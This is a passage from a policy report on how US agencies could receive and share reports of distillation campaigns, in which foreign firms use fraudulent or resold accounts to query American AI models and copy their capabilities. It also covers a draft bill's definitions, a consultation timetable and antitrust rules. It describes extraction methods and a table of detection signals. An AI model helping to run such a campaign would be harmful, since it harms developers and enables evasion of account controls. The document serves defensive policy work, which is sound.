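One solution is for one agency to receive the reports and others to act on them. Suppose a developer reports 500 linked accounts to CISA. CISA removes the developer's name and most of the customer data, then sends other developers the payment details and network origins that the accounts have in common, all on the same day. If the developer agrees, CISA also sends the full file to BIS and the FBI, which can spend months building a case.

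The drawback of this arrangement is that a developer could refuse to pass on cases that embarrass it, and the government would know about a serious campaign without being able to act on the report. Officials might accept that for most distillation reports but insist on referring certain cases, such as when a reseller in the United States is supplying a company on the Entity List. They would need to tell companies about these exceptions in advance, because one unexpected referral could discourage every participant.

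### The AI playbook and the AI-ISAC

CISA already has a reporting procedure that developers could use. In January 2025 its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, inviting AI companies to report security incidents and vulnerabilities voluntarily. CISA asks the company to describe how and when it found the problem, which AI systems were affected and what the attacker did, and to include technical details that would help others recognise it. The company can mark how widely CISA may share the information.

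These questions suit an intrusion better than a distillation campaign, where the model works normally and many of the accounts may have paid for their use. It therefore isn't obvious which system the incident "affected". A developer could still send a useful report through this channel, but CISA's analysts would have to know why a detail such as a payment card shared by 40 accounts matters.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a more permanent body, an ISAC for AI (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, would set it up with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy at the White House. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector such as banking or water.

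On 3 February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said that a draft memo on the centre was still circulating within the government and that he knew of no launch date. According to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), officials were trying to avoid duplicating what companies already had and to balance government and industry leadership. That balance matters because members normally run an ISAC themselves, whereas the Action Plan called for Homeland Security to create and run this one, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

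Andersen also wanted to get the design right so that industry would not feel the need to form a parallel group. About two months later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced that they would share information on Chinese copying through the Frontier Model Forum, their existing non-profit. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from FDD, a Washington national security institute, welcomed the move but also called for the government to speed up work on the AI-ISAC. The centre does not appear to have opened since. The delay did not prevent a separate channel, though the Forum dates from 2023 and the companies might have used it anyway.

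It is also unclear how well the AI-ISAC would suit model theft. Under the Action Plan, the centre would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive gave phishing, autonomous malware and flaws in AI models as examples. A water company needs to hear about those threats, but it has no use for a Chinese reseller's payment details, and sharing them with more members raises the risk of a leak. Distillation reports would need to go to a closed group within the centre, made up of developers, cloud providers and perhaps routing services.

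CISA might be able to start such a group without waiting for the AI-ISAC. In February it was replacing the framework it used to consult infrastructure companies, and Andersen said the new one would allow working groups on particular topics. Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, reported in July on what appears to be the replacement. A working group could agree on what companies should report and to whom, although it would still need staff to handle the reports.

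### Gold Eagle

The administration has moved faster on software vulnerabilities, launching Gold Eagle in July 2026 as a clearinghouse for flaws that advanced AI systems find. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that AI developers and providers of essential services will share the vulnerabilities they discover and coordinate their responses. Engineers from industry and government confirm that a flaw is real, decide how urgent it is and work on a fix. Officials hope this will stop several teams from working on the same flaw.

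Gold Eagle doesn't cover model theft, and adding it would take more than a new reporting category. An engineer can usually confirm a software flaw by reproducing it on a test machine. Nobody can rerun a distillation campaign to check who was behind it, so the host would have to compare records from several companies. A software fix also protects everyone who installs it, while closing a batch of accounts only helps until the attacker opens new ones.

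Gold Eagle's members also have different interests. They include banks and utilities, which have no reason to see a developer's customer records. According to Reuters, they also include developers of open-source AI models, some of which may compete with the closed models the reports would cover.

Gold Eagle does show that the administration can set up an exchange within weeks when it wants one. The executive order that required it came in June. By contrast, more than six months after the Action Plan proposed the AI-ISAC, officials were still discussing a draft memo.

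### CISA's lost ground

Gold Eagle also shows how CISA's position has changed. Finding and warning about software flaws had been central to its work, but under a May draft of the order, the Treasury would set up the clearinghouse with help from CISA, the White House and the NSA. According to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), CISA had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, had not replaced its chief AI officer, and was not among the agencies that got early access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities.

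A second industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. This is one anonymous person's view, but a company that reports voluntarily does need a contact who will still be in the job when it follows up.

CISA has begun to rebuild its staff. Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026) reported a plan to hire 329 people for critical roles, with about 180 tentative offers due by the end of June. Even if all 329 join, that is less than half of the 766 posts that the president's budget proposal would cut. New staff would also need time to learn how distillation campaigns work. CISA may still be the best host in principle, but a developer choosing where to send a report this year would have good reason to ask whether CISA has the staff to read it.

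### The White House task force

On 4 October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

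Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and the public. According to *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), published by the conservative news site Townhall, it will also review how agencies hear about AI-related breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and suggest how the government could respond better. Townhall says the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the government's role in overseeing it, which gives a deadline of around 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

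The review could settle who receives distillation reports, if the task force decides they fall within its remit. A campaign that uses paid accounts to collect ordinary answers doesn't have to involve a hack or a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety rules). Developers that want the question settled should probably raise it with the task force before it reports.

The task force would be an awkward recipient because its leader oversees the intelligence agencies, and the FTC can bring antitrust and consumer protection cases against the companies sharing the reports. But the task force's members together have enough authority to tell other agencies what to do with a report, an authority CISA has often lacked.

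CISA has no visible part in the task force, as Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* the day after the announcement. Four weeks later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force, and experts thought the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). CISA may be contributing in private, but companies looking for a contact would not know that.

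The leadership changed again in November. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, reported that Clayton would also run the Office of the National Cyber Director until the Senate confirms a permanent head. This puts intelligence, AI coordination and cyber policy under one person, which might make it easier to agree on a single host. But the cyber post is temporary, and Sabin (2026), in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, described a leadership vacuum in federal cybersecurity. An arrangement that depends on Clayton's personal authority may end when he no longer has that authority.

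### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

A proposal from August 2026 would strengthen CISA's claim to receive the reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, wants the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, alongside the existing 16, and to put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. The sector would cover model weights, data centres, chips and the platforms that serve models to customers, so developers and cloud providers would both belong to it.

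*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes the benefits of designation as priority for government help, free security software, incident response and real-time threat intelligence tailored to the sector. The intelligence would help most against distillation, since developers cannot see who is behind an anonymous account. The software and incident response would do more against weight theft, because they help find and remove intruders.

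Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, told Johnson that CISA made the most sense because it already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that cross several of them. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expected the government to cover leading AI models eventually, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology. He also predicted that agencies would fight over who would lead, which seems likely given how much of the work has already gone to Commerce and the Treasury.

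Designation might also make companies less willing to talk. A 2022 law directs CISA to write a rule that will require many infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents. If the rule came to cover AI developers, their reporting to CISA would no longer be purely voluntary. CISA would probably learn of more intrusions, but companies' lawyers might then review every informal conversation with the agency, including those about distillation.

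### One host or several

The main argument for having one agency receive all the reports is that attackers spread their accounts across several companies. If OpenAI reports its part of a campaign to the FBI, Microsoft reports to CISA and Amazon reports to BIS, each agency sees only one part, and nobody notices that the accounts share payment details.

A single host also gives companies one set of rules and one point of contact. But it leaves them without a backup if it fails, as a company that had relied only on CISA might have discovered in 2025. No single agency can trace payments, restrict chip sales, collect foreign intelligence and also test the resulting model.

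It therefore makes sense for one agency to receive the reports and several to use them. The others could place staff there, so that an NSA analyst could check a suspicious network without every NSA office receiving the customer records. Wider access would bring in more expertise but make companies more guarded about what they report, so the receiving agency would have to specify who can see which information.

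The Action Plan leaves room for several agencies to build their own reporting channels. *Total Policy Actions*, an online index of the plan's tasks, lists the AI-ISAC separately from a task that involves the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies in working with companies on AI security. A developer could have to explain the same attack campaign at two sets of meetings.

A second group in the same sector can be useful. AT&T and seven other communications companies set up their own ISAC even though their sector already had one that works through CISA, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (2026). Eight large companies may tell one another things that they would not tell a bigger group. Having two groups causes problems when both ask the same people for the same information, or when each assumes that the other has passed on a warning.

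Duplication can also make weak evidence look strong. If a developer reports a suspected reseller to both CISA and the FBI, and both inform the NSA, an analyst there may mistake the two reports for independent sightings. The host could prevent this by numbering each original report and keeping that number on every copy, even after removing the company's name.

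## Running the consultation: who is asked, about what, by when

In a consultation, an agency can put the same questions to every developer, and to cloud providers and researchers who would never have filed a report. If it only waits for reports, it learns just what companies choose to tell it. The most detailed plan for a consultation is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) (the "Model Theft Bill"), which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced on 15 April. The bill would give the Commerce Department about six months to work out who is copying American models and how. In early December 2026 it was not law and did not look likely to pass before the end of the year.

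### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records a 43 to 0 vote for the bill on 22 April, after members adopted one amendment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026) moves responsibility for the assessment of attacks and a public list of attackers from the State Department to Commerce. It does not change the definition of an attack, the consultation or the deadlines.

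Without the amendment, Commerce would have consulted companies for an assessment that State was writing. The amendment removed that awkward split, but one department would now receive the confidential reports, publish the list of attackers and maintain the Entity List, which may make companies more guarded about what they report.

The annual defence authorisation act was a possible route through Congress for the Model Theft Bill, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) noted. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists four chip-export bills whose wording lawmakers were circulating for the final act. The Model Theft Bill is not among them. On 4 December, Eastland reported for Bloomberg that congressional leaders had cleared three of the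 four. Congress had not yet released the final text, so the Model Theft Bill could still be added.

A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and bills that have not passed by then expire. Democrats will control both chambers. Nobody from either party voted against the bill in committee, so someone may well reintroduce it. Commerce could probably run most of the consultation without a new law, because participation is voluntary.

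### What counts as an attack

Under the bill, a model extraction attack means extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The attacker must also break the rules of access in at least one of these ways:

- getting round technical, contractual or geographic restrictions, or identity checks
- using fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
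- violating terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to build or improve another model

A Chinese developer that buys false accounts from a reseller and trains on the answers probably does all of these. A foreign company that opens one account in its own name and trains on the answers may violate only the terms, but that is enough to count as an attack. Training that the terms allow, or that the owner has expressly permitted, is not an attack.

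Weight theft is probably outside the definition, which refers to "such querying". An employee who copies the weights onto a drive has not queried the model. The bill's opening section does list model weights among the things that attackers acquire, and WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms* reports a similar explanation from the sponsor. If Commerce wanted to hear about weight theft, it would have to ask about it separately.

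The customer's purpose is the hardest part to establish, because a developer can see the prompts but not what the customer does with the answers. The bill allows investigators to infer purpose from all the circumstances together and gives some examples, each of which also has an innocent explanation.

| Circumstance in the bill | What it might look like | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Volume, structure, pattern, coordination or timing of queries | Variations of one prompt arrive tens of thousands of times | A business is processing a large archive |
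| Concentration on specific capabilities | Nearly every prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning | A university is testing how well the model reasons |
| Coordinated use of several accounts | 200 accounts share a payment card | One employer is paying for its staff |
| A match with another model's development timeline | Traffic surges just before a rival's release | The rival is comparing its finished model with the competition |

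The innocent explanations become less plausible when several of these signs appear together, but the bill sets no minimum for any of them and gives no guidance on how to weigh them. Developers will also struggle to establish the timeline, because they know when a rival released a model but usually not when it trained one, though intelligence agencies may know more.

Investigators should ask developers for evidence about both why a customer wanted the outputs and how it got access, because purpose alone does not establish an attack. A company whose business is testing AI models, for example, could match every row of the table and still have complied with the terms.

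The assessment covers only "entities of concern". The definition includes companies in China, Russia or other countries that the government designates, companies those countries control, and any foreign person who attempts a model extraction attack, wherever they are. Taken literally, it includes a Canadian student who trains a small model on a chatbot's answers in breach of the chatbot's terms. An American company can't be an entity of concern, so xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models would not be covered.

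A separate definition covers proxy resellers. A "fraudulent account network provider" is a foreign entity that knowingly gives entities of concern accounts that bypass a developer's location restrictions. A provider can meet this definition even if none of its customers are distilling models, and most of them probably are not. Services are exempt if all they do is disguise users' locations to protect free expression. Resellers based in the United States would not qualify, but Commerce could still ask developers about them.

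### What section 4 would require

Section 4 of the bill gives Commerce 180 days from enactment to determine who has attacked American closed models and who has supplied false accounts. Commerce would work with the agencies on the Operating Committee for Export Policy, which handles disputes over export licences. The bill doesn't name CISA, the NSA or the FBI, although each may hold information needed for the assessment.

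The assessment must identify the countries involved, any support from their governments, and the attackers' methods. It must also estimate the number of attempted attacks over the previous two calendar years and the damage from successful ones, and compare the strengths and weaknesses of different ways of detecting attacks. Commerce must also describe how the government is helping the targets and propose a strategy for working with allies.

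Section 4(c) requires Commerce to consult the owners of targeted models while it does this work, along with other companies, academic experts, industry forums and "other appropriate entities". The bill states that the owners' participation is voluntary and gives Commerce no power to compel anyone else. The consultation must identify patterns in attackers' behaviour and develop best practices for defence and for recognising the account suppliers. The section is titled "Public Consultation" but requires no hearing or public comment period, so private interviews would satisfy it.

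Section 4(f) requires a channel for owners to report attacks to Commerce quickly and confidentially. A cloud provider might qualify as an owner, because the bill's definition includes anyone with sufficient contractual rights over a particular deployment of a model. A routing service that just forwards requests probably would not, even though it may hold the only record linking a request to a customer.

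Under section 4(g), Commerce would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of people and entities that conducted or directed attacks in the past year. The list could stay online for up to five years. Section 4(h) requires public guidance on detecting, preventing and responding to attacks within 210 days of enactment. A report to Congress is due by the same deadline, with annual updates for three years.

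Commerce could not reveal an owner's confidential information in the list or the guidance without the owner's express permission. These clauses protect only owners, so a payment company or academic who contributed to the consultation would need a separate promise of confidentiality.

### A timetable from 1 January 2027

If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, the assessment would be due on 30 June and the guidance on 30 July. The bill sets no dates for the consultation itself. Commerce would need time at the start to arrange secure communications and time at the end to clear the findings with other agencies, so it would have about four months for most of the questions. Commerce could divide them up as follows.

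| Month in 2027 | Whom to ask | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and any other targeted developer | Which campaigns do you know of from 2025 and 2026? Will you preserve the records? |
| February | The same developers, separately | For each campaign, what were the dates, accounts and capabilities targeted? What shows the purpose, and who was behind it? |
| March | Cloud providers, routing services and payment companies | Do these payment details and network origins match any of your customers? |
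| April | Academic experts and the Frontier Model Forum | Which of these signs would also catch honest customers? Which cases are one campaign seen twice? |
| May | Developers and cloud providers again | What is wrong with the draft? What evidence contradicts it? |
| June | Agencies with relevant intelligence | Does your information support each name? The assessment is due on 30 June. |
| July | Developers and engineers at smaller companies | May we publish this detail? Could you follow this advice? The guidance is due on 30 July. |

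In January, Commerce would also have to decide what to count. Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure described campaigns by three companies that used 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges. Any of those figures could be the "number of attempted model extraction attacks". Counting campaigns makes the most sense, but a developer that sees one third of a campaign may report it as a whole one. Commerce can correct for that only if it asks everyone for the same details, such as start dates and shared payment methods.

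Commerce has good reason to interview developers separately in February, because two companies that name the same attacker provide stronger evidence if neither has heard the other's account. It can then take the details their accounts share to the cloud providers in March. It should start with narrow questions, such as whether a particular payment card appears in their records, before asking for anyone's name or prompts.

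Academics could contribute more if Commerce gave them anonymised real cases of model theft, mixed with traffic from legitimate heavy users, and asked them to tell the two apart. Their mistakes would show which signs of theft are unreliable. A general discussion of detection methods would be easier to organise but would probably produce advice that the developers already know.

Commerce would have to start drafting the guidance in February, while the developers are explaining what worked, rather than wait for the assessment. Only 30 days separate the two deadlines, and Commerce needs some of that time to get owners' permission and check the advice with people who would use it.

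The bill sets no deadline for opening the confidential channel or publishing the attackers list. Without a temporary channel in January, Commerce would be asking companies for sensitive records before it could receive them confidentially. If Commerce counted back one year from 30 June 2027, the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 would be too old to put the companies behind them on the list, unless those companies had kept attacking. The six companies that US agencies accused in September 2026 could still appear if the evidence included attacks after June 2026.

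Commerce would also have to arrange a vote on the Entity List by 30 July. Section 5(a) refers to entities identified after the initial assessment, under the bill's provision for routine follow-up. If the assessment finished on its deadline, the vote would cover only entities Commerce identified in the next 30 days. That is probably a drafting mistake, since it would leave out the attackers the government had spent six months identifying. The separate power to freeze assets under section 5(b) covers entities identified either during the assessment or after it.

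The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031, or $7 million a year from 2027, and require the equivalent of five more full-time employees. The estimate is based on similar federal programmes that share threat information. Five people could run an online platform and write reports, but that looks like too few to also check developers' logs well enough to justify sanctions. Congress would also have to provide the money separately.

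### The sponsors' case for penalties

Huizenga wants the government to penalise companies that copy American models. In a statement in the Straits Times article *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, he called extraction attacks "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion". He also cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos as a reason to keep such capabilities from China.

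A distiller still needs chips to train its own model. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, therefore overstates the case when it argues that distillation lets China get round US chip export controls by copying American models instead of training its own. IAPS argues more carefully that access to advanced chips lets a distiller make more use of the outputs it collects. This is a reason to link the assessment to chip policy, but it also means the bill would address only part of the problem.

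Just Security argues that developers' own defences cannot change the incentives, since Chinese companies gain a lot from these campaigns and lose little when a developer bans their accounts. It also supports the wording that the president "may" impose sanctions, because he could threaten them and see whether the attacks stop before deciding.

This is a reasonable plan for deterrence, but it makes the consultation harder because a company's description of suspicious accounts might help cut a foreign competitor off from American suppliers.

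### When the witnesses are competitors

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would supply much of the evidence against companies that sell cheaper rivals to their products. This could distort the results even if they invent nothing. A developer might investigate Moonshot's traffic thoroughly and a smaller European customer's traffic hardly at all, because it worries more about Moonshot. It might also leave out cases where its own safeguards failed badly.

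In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, a critique for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado objects that the list of attackers would probably rest on companies' disclosures rather than independently verified evidence. A wrongly listed company could suffer harm without ever learning why the government listed it. Maldonado wants each listing to come with a public summary of the evidence that leaves out classified sources.

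Just Security in effect replies that the assessment would increase transparency. The government already adds companies to the Entity List on evidence it doesn't publish, and much of the public debate about distillation has relied on the targeted developers' own claims. A report to Congress with regular updates would at least give someone outside the executive branch a record to examine. The report could also cover how much a particular Chinese company depends on distillation, which the public evidence does not show.

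Both points can be right, and the process that Just Security defends could easily include a summary of evidence. But the bill sets no standard of proof for the list and no procedure for challenging a listing. Commerce could make up for some of this in the consultation. For example, it could require another company's records or government intelligence to support a developer's accusation before it lists anyone. It could also invite the accused company to respond, since "other appropriate entities" is broad enough to allow that. The company might deny everything, but it might also identify an account that belonged to someone else.

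The cloud providers' interests partly balance those of the developers. According to Just Security, industry groups have already complained about the compliance burden on cloud services. If Commerce put DeepSeek on the Entity List, an American platform that hosts DeepSeek's models would have to check its dealings with the company and might have to end some of them, so it has a financial reason to question weak evidence. Google and Microsoft have interests on both sides, because each develops closed models and also hosts other companies' models.

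### Private terms and public penalties

Maldonado's other main objection is that the definition relies too heavily on terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between developers and change often. A developer could put more foreign customers at risk of sanctions by changing its terms. Maldonado would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and add protection for academic research, security testing and open-source development.

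The bill is slightly narrower than this suggests. Breaking a contract term counts as a model extraction attack only if the term specifically prohibits using the outputs to build or improve another model. The president can also ignore minor cases. But the bill sets no minimum scale, so Commerce has to determine which entities have carried out even small attacks. Together with the broad definition of an entity of concern, this gives foreign researchers good reason to be nervous.

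Maldonado's version also has a drawback. A large foreign company could buy access under its own name, ignore the ban on training and still fall outside the definition. That may be acceptable, since the developer would know whom to ban or sue. The consultation is much more useful for finding customers who hide their identity than for settling contract disputes with known ones.

Even without an amendment, Commerce could ask developers to report large, concealed campaigns first and to say which allegations are based only on a breach of their terms of service. It could then put the terms-of-service cases in a separate part of the assessment.

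IAPS supports the bill but wants other changes. It wants to require updates at least once a year for five years, instead of once a year for three, because models develop quickly. It also wants to fix a mismatch between the assessment, which has to examine only detection, and the guidance, which must also cover prevention and response. The consultation already has to develop best practices for defence, so Commerce could fill most of this gap by asking about prevention and response in February.

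IAPS would also bar federal agencies from using models made by entities of concern, and would treat those identified in the assessment as engaged in significant trade secret theft. The second change would make another set of sanctions easier to use. It would also make the broad definition more dangerous, because a breach of terms could then be labelled trade secret theft.

### What comes back to the companies

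The confidential channel in section 4(f) runs from companies to Commerce, and the section does not require Commerce to send information back. But the Congressional Budget Office describes the bill as requiring the department to share information about threats with model owners, and Just Security presumes that the channel will work in both directions in practice.

They may turn out to be right, but the text guarantees companies only the public list and the public guidance. Suppose OpenAI reports a reseller's payment details in February 2027. Anthropic might have to wait until 30 July and then receive only general advice about resellers. By then the payment details would probably be useless, and Anthropic might never receive them, because Commerce could not publish them without OpenAI's permission.

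NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop on 14 May, describes information sharing as a continuous exchange in two or more directions. It describes incident reporting as typically one-way, from a company to an authority after an incident, and incident response as containing the damage in real time. The bill calls its channel an "information sharing mechanism", but by these definitions it looks more like voluntary incident reporting.

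The slides also warn against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. The bill imposes no such duty, but the warning still applies, because Commerce could receive a good report and have no procedure for promptly warning other developers. Another warning is about deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Six months may be enough to describe the attackers' methods, but it is not long to establish which company ordered a campaign that ran through several resellers.

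A short addition to section 4(f) could require Commerce to remove customer data and the reporting company's name from a report and send it to the other targeted developers within, say, two days. It could also require Commerce to tell the reporting company what happened to its report. IAPS has proposed a different addition that would allow confidential sharing within the government. That would help an NSA analyst check a suspicious network but would not by itself get a warning to Anthropic.

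Developers could also warn one another directly, but the bill does not settle whether competition law allows this. A separate proposal, described in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), would give them a legal defence for doing so.

### Agreeing on a definition first

Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced a milder alternative, the AI Cyber Defense Act, on 22 October. It would have NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks and then develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that the definition would have to distinguish attacks from the ordinary sharing that has helped open models develop.

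Harrigan told Johnson that rivals could stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5 to 10% of the cost, then overtake them if the US market faltered. The percentage is his estimate, and the public evidence on distillation is too weak to confirm it. His argument seems to support something stronger than voluntary standards, which might make copying harder but would not penalise it.

MeriTalk reports that the bill's list of people to consult includes businesses that develop, sell or license AI systems, as well as those that supply substantial computing power, data or technical services. This would clearly include cloud providers, and probably many routing services. The bill excludes businesses from certain countries, but reports differ on which ones. Johnson lists Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, while MeriTalk adds Cuba.

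An AI Cybersecurity Roundtable would also bring AI companies together with the operators of critical infrastructure. It would cover the use of AI to defend places such as hospitals and power grids, rather than model theft.

If both bills became law on 1 January 2027, Commerce would have to finish its assessment by 30 June, while NIST would only have to begin talking to companies by then. NIST would have no deadline for developing the standards on distillation, and after establishing them it would have up to a year to put them on its website. A developer could wait until 2028 or later for advice.

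| | Model Theft Bill | AI Cyber Defense Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | Commerce Department | NIST, within Commerce |
| Definition of an attack | Written into the bill | NIST and industry would agree on one |
| Within 180 days | Complete the assessment | Begin consulting companies |
| Public advice | Due within 210 days | Up to a year after the standards exist |
| Consequences for attackers | Public list, possible Entity List placement and sanctions | None |
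| Channel for confidential reports | Yes, to Commerce | Not in the reported provisions |

Defining an attack first would make developers' reports easier to compare, and companies would probably speak more freely if the consultation did not produce a list of attackers. But they would also be helping to define an offence of which they are the victims. That is less troubling if the only result is a voluntary standard, but it would matter much more if Commerce later used the definition for sanctions.

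Commerce could ask NIST staff to lead a short exercise in January 2027, without waiting for NIST to finish. Developers, cloud providers and academics would classify the same 20 anonymised cases. Any disagreements would show where the definition was unclear before Commerce sent out its questions in February.

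## Legal protection for companies that share

Before a developer sends a rival the payment details behind a group of suspicious accounts, its lawyers will want to know whether sharing them could look like collusion, whether a customer could sue, and whether the information could become public. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), the law behind CISA's automated exchange, resolves most of these questions for ordinary hacking. It is less clear whether the Act covers distillation through false accounts, and the Act was days from expiring in early December 2026.

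### Antitrust law and the 2014 statement

American antitrust law bans some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, whatever their purpose. Courts and agencies judge most others under the "rule of reason", comparing the state of competition under the agreement with what it would be otherwise. They mainly consider whether the agreement would make it easier or more profitable for the companies to raise prices, or to cut output, quality, service or innovation.

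The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* applied this test to threat sharing in 2014. The agencies would first consider why companies were sharing, and they regarded protecting networks as a valuable purpose. They would then look at what was shared. A rival can't learn about future prices or business plans from technical information such as an attacker's network address. Finally, they would ask whether the exchange was likely to harm competition, which they thought unlikely in most cases. They concluded that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

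The agencies had only one real cybersecurity case to draw on. In 2000 the Justice Department reviewed a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit, to let energy companies exchange best practices and information about vulnerabilities. The companies might later also share live reports of attacks. The department decided that the plan's bans on discussing prices, purchasing and future product innovation should be enough to protect competition.

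AI developers could adopt the same bans, though the ban on discussing future products would be harder to follow. Attackers go after new models quickly, as MiniMax did, so the most useful warning might come just before a release. But competitors would learn from that warning what the developer was about to launch.

The statement also offers limited protection. It describes how two federal agencies intend to enforce the law, so it does not stop a state or a private company from suing. It relies on guidelines for collaboration between competitors that the agencies published in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. FDD adds that the statement left out information that could reveal business details or affect prices, and argues that developers could face prosecution for sharing large quantities of user data. Prosecution seems unlikely if developers share only what they need to find attackers, but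 sharing customer records in bulk would be much harder to defend.

According to Just Security, narrow sharing about distillation would probably survive a rule-of-reason review, but each case needs its own analysis, and cautious company lawyers will slow the sharing down. Just Security cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that developers were sharing little about distillation because they were unsure what the existing guidance allowed.

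The Law Reform Institute, the organisation behind that analysis, has asked the Justice Department and the FTC for guidance. It would like a joint statement, like the one from 2014, confirming that narrow cooperation against distillation and other AI security risks does not raise antitrust concerns. Congress could then make the protection permanent. A more modest option is for developers to describe their own exchange to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, as the energy companies did. The letter would state only the department's present intentions, but it would address the fields and rules the developers planned to use.

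### The exemption in the 2015 Act

Congress went further than the agencies in section 1503(e) of title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*). Under this provision, companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a cybersecurity threat. The exemption covers federal antitrust law, including the FTC's power over unfair methods of competition, and state antitrust laws consistent with federal law.

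The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* section limits this protection. Companies still may not fix prices, divide up a market, monopolise it or organise a boycott. They also cannot use the Act to exchange prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition.

The reference to boycotts matters for how companies respond to distillation. For example, OpenAI can tell Anthropic and Google that 40 accounts share a payment card, and each company can then decide whether to close the matching accounts on its own service. An agreement by all three to refuse to serve a particular reseller is riskier, even if the refusal is justified. The Justice Department made a similar distinction in 1998, when it approved exchanges about the Year 2000 computer bug but warned companies not to agree to avoid certain suppliers.

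### Should AI companies have their own exemption?

*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The exemption apparently did not survive later negotiations. Congress could also take up the legal defence Senator Adam Schiff has proposed.

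The public argument has mostly been about requests that go beyond threat sharing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned whether this would strengthen the largest firms. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes a broad exemption that AI companies wanted for a coordinated slowdown of development. A slowdown would affect competition far more than exchanging payment details would, so these objections are weaker against threat sharing.

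Antitrust concerns still have some force, because developers could use a threat exchange to exclude competitors. Suppose OpenAI reports that a start-up's accounts look like distillation, and Anthropic and Google close the start-up's accounts the same day. If the report was wrong, the start-up has lost access to three leading models at once, and it may have been about to compete with all three companies.

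Sharing could also help developers align their prices, even without an agreement between them. If reports included each customer's plan and monthly volume, OpenAI could work out which discounts Google offered and stop trying to beat them. National Law Review describes an FTC case about two competing hair restoration businesses that exchanged price floors, discounts and expansion plans. The FTC did not allege that an agreement resulted, but it obtained a consent order because the exchange made coordination easier.

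These are good reasons to write an exemption narrowly. It could list the kinds of data that developers may share, require each company to make its own decisions about accounts, and let customers challenge mistakes. Such a list would probably also help the lawyers more than a general promise that reasonable cooperation is legal.

### What counts as a threat

The Act's protections apply only to cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a cyber threat indicator is information necessary to describe or identify any of the following, alone or in combination:

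- malicious reconnaissance, which means probing or watching a system to find its weak points
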